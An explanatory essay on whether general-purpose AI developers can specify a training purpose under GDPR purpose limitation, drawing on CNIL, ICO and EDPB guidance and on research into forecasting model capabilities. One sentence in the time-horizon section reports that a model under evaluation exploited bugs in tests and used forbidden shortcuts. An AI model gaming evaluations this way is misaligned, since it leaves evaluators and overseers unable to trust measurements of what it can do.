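# Can General-Purpose AI Models Meet a Requirement to Specify Their Purpose in Advance?

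## What the purpose requirement asks, and why general-purpose models have difficulty with it

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that requires an organisation to decide what it wants personal data for before collecting them, and restricts what it may do with them afterwards. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a medical record, a customer number, or a forum post whose author someone could trace. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller, and it is responsible for compliance. The rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The United Kingdom has its own version.

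General-purpose AI models fit this rule badly. Such a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into products its developer never thought of. Developers train the best-known kind, the large language models behind chatbots, on enormous collections of text, much of it by or about identifiable people, when nobody can list everything the finished model will do.

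### The two halves of Article 5(1)(b)

Under the first half, purpose specification, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Biega and Finck (2021) explain each of these adjectives in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. A specified purpose is precise enough for the controller to work out which safeguards it needs. An explicit purpose is expressed clearly enough for the people concerned to understand. A legitimate purpose also complies with the rest of the law, including employment and discrimination law.

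The second half deals with further processing, which means using data for a purpose other than the one for which the controller collected them. The GDPR forbids this only where the new purpose is incompatible with the old one. The Article 29 Working Party was the advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) presents the rule as a compromise that lets people predict what will happen to their data and leaves controllers some freedom when old data turn out to be useful for something new. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the UK regulator, gives a clear example of incompatibility, in which a family doctor passes the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holidays to patients in need of rest. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for deciding harder cases.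 The person's consent or certain laws can permit a new purpose even if it is incompatible.

Both halves of the requirement are more than forty years old. The OECD's *Guidelines governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (2013), a revision that left the basic principles of 1980 unchanged, call for a purpose to be specified "not later than at the time of data collection". The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108, put the rule into a treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) states that nobody should be allowed to store data "for undefined purposes".

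In Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Parliament amended the UK wording to make explicit that the rule covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise". AI developers take much of their text from websites and have no contact with the people who wrote it, so they might otherwise have argued that the rule did not cover that text.

### Duties that depend on the stated purpose

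The Article 29 Working Party described purpose specification as a "pre-requisite" for other data protection duties. For example, a dental practice might collect phone numbers to remind patients of their appointments. Article 13 of the GDPR obliges it to tell a patient this purpose when it takes her number. Article 5(1)(c) limits the practice to data that are necessary for its purposes, so it may ask for her number but not her employer's name. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long it may keep the number in a form that identifies her. Once she moves to another dentist, the practice no longer needs the number for reminders, and she can have it erased under Article 17. Without a specified purpose, nobody could tell whether the practice had collected too much data or kept it too long.

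The balancing of interests also depends on the purpose. A controller needs one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and companies that train models on scraped text usually rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the Irish regulator about AI models, sets out a three-step test. The controller first identifies a legitimate interest. It then shows that the processing is necessary for that interest and that there is no less intrusive way to pursue it. Finally, it weighs the interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it wants to use. This weighing considers what those people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on what the controller told them.

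Biega and Finck doubt that specification alone restrains controllers. They argue that a controller with a good lawyer can make almost any lawful purpose pass. "Improving user experience" is too vague, but a video service that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" will probably satisfy a regulator, and may then handle the data exactly as before. They regard compatible use as the stronger constraint, because it holds the controller to whatever it wrote. Their criticism is fair if specification is taken alone, but less convincing once the duties that depend on the purpose are considered. A narrow purpose reduces the data that count as necessary, while a broad one makes it harder for the controller to justify each category of data or defend its side of the balance.

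### Purpose, interest, capability and use

People discussing AI models often use four terms as if they were interchangeable. Suppose an online retailer trains a model on customers' emails to its help desk.

- **Interest** is what the controller stands to gain. The retailer wants to spend less on support staff.
- **Purpose** is what the controller processes the data for. The retailer processes the emails to train a model that drafts replies.
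- **Capability** is what the model can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. This model can also tell from the tone of an email which customers are about to leave.
- **Use** is what somebody actually employs the model to do. Every Monday the sales department runs it over the week's emails to decide who gets a discount.

Article 13 of the GDPR treats purpose and interest as separate items, and requires a controller that relies on legitimate interests to tell people both. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest, but most readers would call that a purpose.

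Capability and use are easier to distinguish, because only a use requires somebody's decision. The retailer's model could spot departing customers from the day its training ended, months before anyone in sales heard of it. None of the 26 definitions in Article 4 of the GDPR concerns what a tool can do. The regulation applies to what people do with personal data and why. The EU's AI Act uses another term, "intended purpose", which is the use a provider says a system is meant for.

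### Pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment

A language model passes through three stages, and the controller may change from one to the next.

In pretraining, the developer gathers text, filters it and breaks it into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever the prediction is off. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The model learns skills such as translation and programming because they help it predict text, although no step in the cycle specifies them. This is the main reason a developer cannot tell from its plans what the model will be able to do. The developer is the controller for the personal data in the text because it chooses the sources and the reason for collecting them.

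Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected material, such as model answers written by people or ratings of the model's own answers. It turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. The developer normally does this first, but a customer can do it again. If a bank fine-tunes the model on letters from its account holders, the bank decides why it uses the letters, so it is the controller for them. A developer that only runs the training on the bank's instructions is a processor, the GDPR's word for someone who handles data on another's behalf.

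Deployment means putting the model into use. The developer may run its own chatbot, sell access over the internet, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. If it runs its own chatbot, the developer remains the controller. If a law firm buys access and enters client files, the firm is the controller for those files. If the developer publishes the parameters, it may not know who uses the model.

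The EDPB distinguishes two phases, development and deployment. According to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS's summary of the opinion, development covers every stage before deployment, so it includes the developer's own fine-tuning. The EDPB says that whether the two phases have separate purposes depends on the facts of each case, even where one company carries out both. Where a different company deploys a model that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects that company to have checked that the developer did not build the model by processing data unlawfully. A law firm that deploys a model trained on forum posts may therefore have to ask about posts it has never seen.

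### Where the difficulty lies

Recital 39 of the GDPR calls for purposes to be determined when personal data is collected. For a general-purpose model, collection is the first step. The uses come later, and customers choose many of them without consulting the developer. Some capabilities are discovered even later, when someone thinks to test for them. The developer therefore has to state its purposes when it knows least about the model, and the statement has to cover some decisions that other people will make.

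The duties that depend on the purpose are harder to apply when the purpose is broad. If the purpose is translation, the developer can argue about which texts a translator needs. If it is whatever users may ask for, any post might help a little, so the necessity test excludes almost nothing. A purpose with no end point also sets no date for deleting the data. For data taken from websites, Article 14 requires the developer to inform the people concerned within a month, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer must protect them in other ways, such as publishing the information. Either way, it can describe only what it already knows, and Article 14(4) requires it to provide new information before it processes the same data for another purpose. In the balancing test, the EDPB counts "the potential further uses of the model" among the factors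 that may bear on people's reasonable expectations, and concedes that the variety of those uses may be hard for them to understand.

Part of this difficulty predates general-purpose models. Biega and Finck point out that rich data about many people allow a company to infer things that are not recorded in the data, which makes the consequences of processing hard to judge at the outset. Researchers had already inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from sources such as social media activity and film ratings. But a shop that mines its old sales records chooses the new purpose itself and still holds the records. A model is a separate product from its training data, so its developer can give it to thousands of others, who each have their own purposes, without passing on the original texts.

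Purpose limitation also applies only to personal data, not to the model as such. Personal data can appear in the training text, in the model itself if someone can extract it, and in what users type in or receive. The EDPB accepts that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries are both insignificant. If running such a model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, although it does apply to a user's prompt about a named colleague. A developer who trained a harmless model on forum posts would therefore have to state a purpose under this rule, while one who trained a dangerous model entirely on data about chemicals or computer code would not.

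### A model trained on forum posts

In a hypothetical case, a developer scrapes public posts from online forums where people discuss cooking, debts, illnesses and programming, mostly under usernames. Many of the people posting are identifiable, so the posts contain personal data and the developer is the controller. Before it starts, the developer publishes a notice stating that its purpose is to train a language model that answers questions, translates, summarises and writes code. It then trains the model, offers it as a chatbot and sells access to other businesses.

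Ten months later, tests show that the model has two abilities the notice did not mention. It can find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in, without help. It can also infer people's private traits, such as their age or health, from their writing style.

The two discoveries could affect the forum authors differently. Finding a flaw in a program need not involve information about any person, and it is clearly related to writing code, which is on the list. It could harm whoever runs the faulty software. Inferring traits has no evident link to anything on the list, and it produces new personal data, possibly about people whose posts were used in training. The company did not set out to build either ability, and so far no customer has used them.

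## How much of a model's capability can be foreseen before training

The developer in the forum example named four skills in its notice and later found two more. How much a regulator should fault the developer for the omission depends on whether anyone could have predicted those two skills before the scraping began. Researchers can forecast some properties of a language model very accurately before they train it, but the one they forecast best, the model's average error at predicting text, would not matter to a person reading the notice.

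### Average prediction error

In pretraining, a model predicts text one token at a time, usually a word or part of one. Researchers measure the model's success by its cross-entropy loss, which is its average prediction error over a large body of text it has not seen. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln q. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

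Scaling laws are formulas that relate this loss to the resources a developer puts into training. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, and E, A and α are constants that the developer estimates by training a series of small models. E is the error that would remain with any amount of computation, because text is not perfectly predictable. The developer then uses the constants to calculate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that such forecasts let companies invest enormous sums with relative confidence about the result.

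The loss doesn't provide the information a privacy notice needs, because it averages over everything in the text, from recipes to court judgments, and can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose that one token in 100,000 comes from discussions of software vulnerabilities, and that the model finds these tokens about as hard to predict as any others. If a larger model halves its error on them and improves nowhere else, the average falls by one part in 200,000. No developer would notice that on a chart, even if the model had become much better at spotting vulnerabilities.

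### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that were true of most skills, a developer could test small models carefully and still learn little about what the large one could do.

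Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Ten-token answers fully correct (p^10) |
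|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The accuracy per token rises steadily down the table, while the score stays near zero and then climbs sharply. At p = 0.50, the model would probably answer none of 200 test questions correctly, and the researcher would conclude that it lacked the skill. When Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that give partial credit, many of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over nine in ten of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

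A developer that knows which skill to measure can measure p in its small models, extrapolate it to the large one and calculate p^10, so a jump in the score need not come as a surprise. But the harsh metric is often the one that matters in practice. An attack on a computer system that goes wrong at the ninth of ten steps usually fails, so a rise in p from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the attack's chance of success from about 11% to about 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many jumps are more predictable than they looked, but did not show that they are harmless.

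The debate continues, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as difficult to foresee from smaller models. Under either position, the developer still needs to know how large the forecasting error is likely to be for each skill on its list.

### Forecasts of particular skills

Researchers call a model's performance on tests of particular skills "downstream" performance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on attempts to predict it from pretraining loss. Some earlier work had found that, after a suitable mathematical transformation, scores follow a straight line as the loss falls. The paper found a close fit in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

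*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Its method fits benchmark accuracy directly to the amount of computation used in pretraining, without using the loss as an intermediate step, and accuracy rose predictably on several popular benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since popular benchmarks in one consistent setup are probably easier to predict than a pool of tests from many laboratories. A developer that controls its own experiments is closer to the consistent setup.

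The text a user supplies with a question also affects performance, so *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of that text as a second variable. The researchers fitted their formula to versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B that they had extended to accept longer texts. The formula held across a thousandfold range of training computation and a ten-thousandfold range of text length. It helps a developer that knows what text its customers will supply, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know this.

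*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most precise figures. Some skills improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse, so a single formula may not describe them all. The paper instead trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the predictions were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-shaped curve. The method also worked on tasks and model families that the network had not seen in training.

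With an average error of two points, a developer could say fairly specifically how well a model will answer, say, school science questions. But the network needs existing accuracy figures, so the forecast for a new model comes after training has begun, while data protection law requires the developer to specify the purpose before collecting the text. The developer could use figures from an older or smaller model, but the forecast would be less accurate. An average over 66 tasks may also hide a large error on one of them, and a large error on a dangerous skill would matter more than good forecasts for the other 65.

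All these methods require an existing test. They can help a developer predict how well its model will translate text, but they cannot identify skills the developer forgot to list.

Trends can also change. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be confined to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Caputo's suggestion in 2025 that pretraining was running into its limits now looks dated, but a formula fitted to pretraining computation still leaves out whatever later training and longer reasoning add.

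### Elicitation

Even after training, a developer does not know everything its model can do. People use prompting, tools and further training to bring out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. They may show the model worked examples, let it reason before answering, connect it to a program that runs code, or fine-tune it on a few hundred solved problems.

The simplest technique is to let the model try repeatedly. A model with p = 0.80 gets only 11% of ten-token answers right on the first try. If someone lets it try 20 times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.107)^20, or about 90%, assuming the attempts are independent. With no change to its parameters, the model then matches the first-try score of a model with p = 0.99.

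ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large these effects can be with real models. The games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of them. Frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

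In July, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the software around the model. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the older part of the record. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, gives the scores as 13.3% before the changes and 38.3% after them. The model also produced only a sixth as much text after the changes.

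ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long records. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted setup in November.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
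| March | Frontier models at launch | under 1% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own test | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores in each column come from different models, so differences between them reflect both better training and everything else that changed between releases. Each row compares one model with itself, so the gap between the two scores is due to elicitation. Reasoning effort also affects scores. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

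The standard score went from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, less time than passed between the notice and the discoveries in the forum example. Nobody could have predicted that rise from a series of scores near zero. The July result is a bigger problem for a developer that has to describe its model, because OpenAI underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol even after training it. Although a good score shows that a model has a skill, testers may get a bad score only because they used the wrong settings. Customers can try settings, tools and fine-tuning data that the developer never thought of. The same uncertainty affects capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which some developers and laws require stronger safeguards.

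### How fast task length grows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. It tries out a new model on a small set of tasks to find a suitable setup, then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. Finally it fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as:

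P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one-half probability of success, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and the model often finishes several times faster.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Over the ten months of the forum example, the older rate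 would multiply the horizon by 2.7 and the newer one by 6.9.

Informed people have found these numbers difficult to forecast even a few weeks ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

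That interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It had few very long tasks, and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Until the November update, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts.

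Work that calls for judgement is harder to score. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer that relies only on the time horizon would therefore overestimate its model's ability in some kinds of work.

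The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were consistently too high or too low.

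Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmark results also carry over imperfectly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, but it fits METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

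A developer can therefore be confident that its next model will handle longer software tasks than its last one, but it can predict much less about how long those tasks will be or how useful the model will be for office work.

### Three classes of foreseeability

Capabilities fall into three classes, depending on what a careful developer could know before it collects the data.

Some capabilities are **foreseeable in kind and degree**, meaning that the developer can name the skill and predict roughly how good the model will be at it. Translation between major languages is an example, because good tests exist and small models already translate to some extent, so the developer can extrapolate from their scores. The prediction holds only for the developer's test setup, since a customer with better tools may get more out of the model.

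Other capabilities are **foreseeable only in kind**. The developer can name the skill but cannot predict how good the model will be at it, or which version will first be good enough to matter. Learning an unfamiliar game was one example in March 2026. ARC Prize had published a test for it, so every developer knew models might acquire the skill, but with scores under 1%, they had no reason to expect 70% by November.

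The remaining capabilities are **not foreseen**, meaning that nothing known at the time would have led a careful developer to name them. The forum model might, for example, turn out to predict food recalls from the way people complain about their cooking. No test for this exists, and no plan would have mentioned it. Such a capability does not stay in this class for long, because other developers can list it once someone publishes the discovery. Leaving it out may therefore be excusable at first but careless two years later.

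The developer could foresee that its model might learn to find software vulnerabilities without help, but how well it would do so was much harder to predict. The developer intended the model to write code, and a model that can write code has learned much of what it needs to find faults in it. METR and others already test models on cybersecurity tasks. However, finding a vulnerability takes a series of steps that all have to succeed. If there are ten independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the model succeeds overall with probability p^10, so models may fail almost every time until they are nearly as large as those that succeed. Someone who gives the model a debugger and 20 attempts may also get results that the developer's own tests missed.

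A model's ability to infer people's age or health from their writing style is also foreseeable only in kind, although the developer overlooked it. Researchers were already inferring private traits from online activity before general-purpose models existed, as Biega and Finck pointed out. Pretraining also gives a reason to expect the skill. A teenager and a pensioner finish their sentences differently, so a model that picks up clues about the writer predicts the next word better. The developer could not have learned from average prediction error how accurate the inferences would be. It could have tested small models on posts by people whose age or illnesses it knew, but that would have meant processing more personal data, some of it about health, and it would have needed a purpose for that too.

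Trait inference should count as foreseeable even though nothing in the developer's plans pointed to it, because treating it as unforeseen would reward a developer for not looking. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, uses the standard of what is "reasonably foreseeable", which likewise does not depend on what a particular company thought of. Before scraping the forums, a careful developer could have named both abilities as possible results of training, without promising or ruling out any particular level of skill.

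## How regulators let a developer state the purpose of a model with no fixed use

A careful developer could have named both of the forum model's unlisted abilities before it scraped any posts. It is less clear whether the law expected this, because the GDPR does not explain how to specify a purpose for a product with no fixed use. The French and UK regulators and the EDPB have each suggested an approach. All three let a developer that cannot yet list a model's uses state its purpose at least partly by describing the model itself, but they differ on how much the description must contain.

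### A type of system and a list of capabilities

The CNIL gives the most definite formula. If a developer trains a system for one known use, the purpose of development follows from that use. For example, an organisation might collect photos of trains carrying passengers to train an algorithm that measures crowding. Because measuring crowding is a specific purpose, developing the algorithm for it is also a specific purpose. A developer with several uses in mind may list them all.

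For a general-purpose model, the statement of purpose must include the type of system and its capabilities. The developer must describe the type, such as a large language model or a computer vision system, in terms that the people concerned can understand. It must also list the capabilities it "can reasonably foresee" at the development stage, though the CNIL accepts that nobody can define every future application at that point. The CNIL gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable statements.

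| Sample statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large language model that answers questions, writes text (including computer code), translates, summarises, corrects and classifies text, and analyses feelings | Accepted | Type and capabilities |
| A voice recognition model that identifies a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender | Accepted | Type and capabilities |
| A computer vision model that detects vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture and road signs | Accepted | Type and capabilities |
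| "Development of a generative AI model" | Rejected | No capabilities |
| "Development and improvement of an AI system" | Rejected | No type, no capabilities |
| "Development of a model to identify a person's age" | Rejected | No type |

The last description was rejected because it doesn't say whether the model works from faces, voices or writing, so a reader cannot tell whose data the developer wants. Its aim, identifying someone's age, is the narrowest in the table, and the accepted voice model also estimates age. The formula therefore tests how completely a developer describes its model. Other rules, such as the balancing of interests, cover whether the model is too intrusive.

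In the original wording, all three accepted statements end in "etc.", and the CNIL does not explain how much that word covers. If a developer can use it to add any similar ability later, the list sets no firm limit. The people concerned also learn nothing from the word, so a cautious developer would leave it out.

The CNIL recommends three additions as good practice:

- the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those that would make a system "high risk" under the EU's AI Act
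- functions that the design rules out, as when a language model can handle only short texts or a vision system is too slow to work in real time
- the conditions of use, such as whether the developer will publish the model or sell access to it, with examples of known uses

The recommendation about risky capabilities partly duplicates the compulsory list, which should already include any dangerous capability the developer can reasonably foresee. But highlighting these capabilities makes readers more likely to notice them among the harmless ones.

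A developer can also make the statement more precise as the work goes on. The CNIL suggests listing the excluded functions after testing and validation, when the developer knows more about what the system does. The developer still needs an adequate statement at the start.

### Separate purposes for collection, model and application

In February 2024, the UK regulator, the ICO, proposed in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* that collecting web data, developing a model and developing each application be treated as separate purposes, even if one company does everything. The same language model might support one application that answers customers' emails and another that drafts contracts, and each would need its own purpose. The forum developer would have to explain separately why it scrapes posts, why it trains the model and why it processes what people type into the chatbot.

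The purpose must be detailed enough that the developer, the people whose data it uses in training or deployment, and the regulator can all understand why and how it uses the data. The ICO gives "developing a generative AI model" as an example of a very broad purpose. It warns that developers who rely on such wording will probably struggle to explain what processing it covers, why they need particular kinds of data and how they pass the balancing test. France's regulator, the CNIL, is stricter and rejects almost the same wording outright.

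The ICO concedes that developers may find it harder to define a purpose for the early stages. It asks developers at those stages to consider what functions the model will have and what types of deployment it could lead to. A developer in France can satisfy the compulsory part of the French regulator's formula without mentioning deployment.

In December, the ICO (2024) summarised the 46 consultation responses on purpose limitation, 14 of them from the creative industries. AI developers and some law firms argued that the open-ended uses of generative AI make it hard to be explicit about purpose during development. Many civil society and creative industry respondents argued that "developing a model" is too broad a purpose unless the developer makes the uses clearer. Some civil society groups said that no developer could define an explicit and specific purpose when training a model.

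Both sides therefore agreed that developers have difficulty listing the uses in advance. The developers saw this as a reason to read the requirement generously, while their critics saw it as evidence that the training did not meet the requirement. The wording of Article 5(1)(b) supports the critics, since it makes no exception for products whose uses are hard to predict. But the critics assume that a specific purpose has to be a list of uses, and the French formula shows that a regulator can accept something else.

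Some financial companies that build on other firms' models feared that a purpose fixed during development would limit what they could do with the model later. That fear seems exaggerated under the ICO's approach, because a bank that builds an application sets its own purpose for its customers' data. The fear is more justified if the model still contains personal data from training, because the bank then processes those data too. Other deployers wanted developers to tell them more about foreseeable applications, capabilities and limitations, which is close to what the CNIL requires.

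Trade bodies worried that a detailed purpose could reveal a product to competitors. The ICO replied that data protection law already recognises trade secrets, and that developers can explain their processing without handing over source code. This only partly answers the concern, because a competitor could learn a good deal about an unreleased product from a list of its expected capabilities, even without the code.

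Technology trade bodies also objected that development and deployment are cyclical, for instance when a model keeps learning from its users' conversations. Strictly separating the two would be awkward with such a model, but its users particularly need the separation, because without it they may not realise that the questions they ask the chatbot could later be used for training.

Twelve of the 16 people and organisations that answered the ICO's survey agreed with its overall analysis, and the ICO kept its position. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose. The ICO said it would consider including some in the next version of its main AI guidance. After its response, UK developers had an example of a purpose that is probably too broad, but no example of one that is specific enough.

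### Details the developer already knows

In paragraph 64 of Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells regulators to expect "a certain degree of detail" and an explanation of how the details inform the purpose, but it prescribes no formula. Its examples are the type of model, its expected functionalities and any other relevant context that the developer already knows. That context could include whether the developer will use the model internally or distribute it, and whether the model is mainly intended for research or commercial use. The EDPB thinks some of this should be clear even if the eventual use is still open.

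"Expected" may be narrower than "reasonably foreseeable". The forum developer expected its model to write code. It could have foreseen that the model might also infer people's illnesses from their writing, but it did not plan for this. A developer that reads the EDPB's wording literally could leave out every ability it did not want, including those that would most concern the people whose posts it collects. A regulator would not have to accept that reading, because the EDPB offers its items only as examples.

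The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The paragraph on purpose limitation restates the rule and refers readers to Opinion 28/2024, so it adds nothing about how to word a purpose.

In paragraph 50, the EDPB recommends that the developer of a general-purpose model whose precise use is undecided refer to the objective of its development, indicating whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. This recommendation concerns the developer's legitimate interest, not its purpose. People would learn very little about what a company will do with their data from the statement "We are building this model to sell it." The developer should still include the objective in its purpose statement, because it is part of the known context that paragraph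 64 mentions.

### A statement for the forum model

The forum developer's notice said that it would train a language model that answers questions, translates, summarises and writes code. A fuller statement might read:

> The company collects public posts from forums about cooking, debts, illnesses and programming to train a large language model. It uses the programming posts mainly to teach the model to write code, and the others to teach it everyday language and general knowledge. It expects the model to answer questions, translate, summarise, and write text and code. The model may also become able to find security flaws in software, and to infer people's traits, such as their age or health, from the way they write. The company will sell the model as its own chatbot and as a service for other businesses. A separate notice covers what people type into the chatbot.

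| Requirement | Original notice | Fuller statement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system (CNIL, EDPB) | Met | Met |
| Reasonably foreseeable capabilities (CNIL) | Two missing | Met |
| Riskiest capabilities (CNIL, recommended) | Missing | Met |
| Functions excluded by design (CNIL, recommended) | Missing | Missing |
| Conditions of use (CNIL, recommended) | Missing | Met in outline |
| Separate purposes for each stage (ICO) | Missing | Partly met |
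| Why each stage needs its data (ICO) | Missing | Partly met |
| Expected functionalities (EDPB) | Met | Met |
| Known context of deployment (EDPB) | Missing | Met |

The original notice closely resembles the CNIL's accepted sample for a language model, but it fails the test that the sample illustrates because it omits two abilities that were foreseeable in kind, even though nobody could have predicted how strong they would be. A regulator would approve the notice if it looked only at the sample, but not if it also considered what researchers already knew.

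The fuller statement still names no excluded functions, and the developer may have none to name. The CNIL's examples are all limits on what a system can do, whereas training the chatbot to refuse questions about a stranger's health would leave it able to answer them, and a customer might get it to do so with further training. The statement also falls a little short of the ICO's approach because it does not separate the reasons for scraping from the reasons for training.

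Stating its purpose candidly can create legal problems for this developer. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB considers that an existing court ruling may help developers who collect such data only incidentally and take measures to exclude them. A company that says it scrapes forums about illness would struggle to argue that it collected the health data only incidentally, so it would have to drop those forums or find an exception. Mentioning trait inference could also count against it in the balancing of interests, because the EDPB considers the risk that people will censor themselves if a model could profile them or identify anonymous writers. Vague wording probably appeals to developers partly because it hides both problems.

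### Whether the French sample still describes a language model

Every item in the CNIL's sample list for a language model involves taking in text and returning text, which is a fair description of an early chatbot. By late 2026, language models can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and complete long software tasks. Neither ability is on the list, though its "etc." might cover them.

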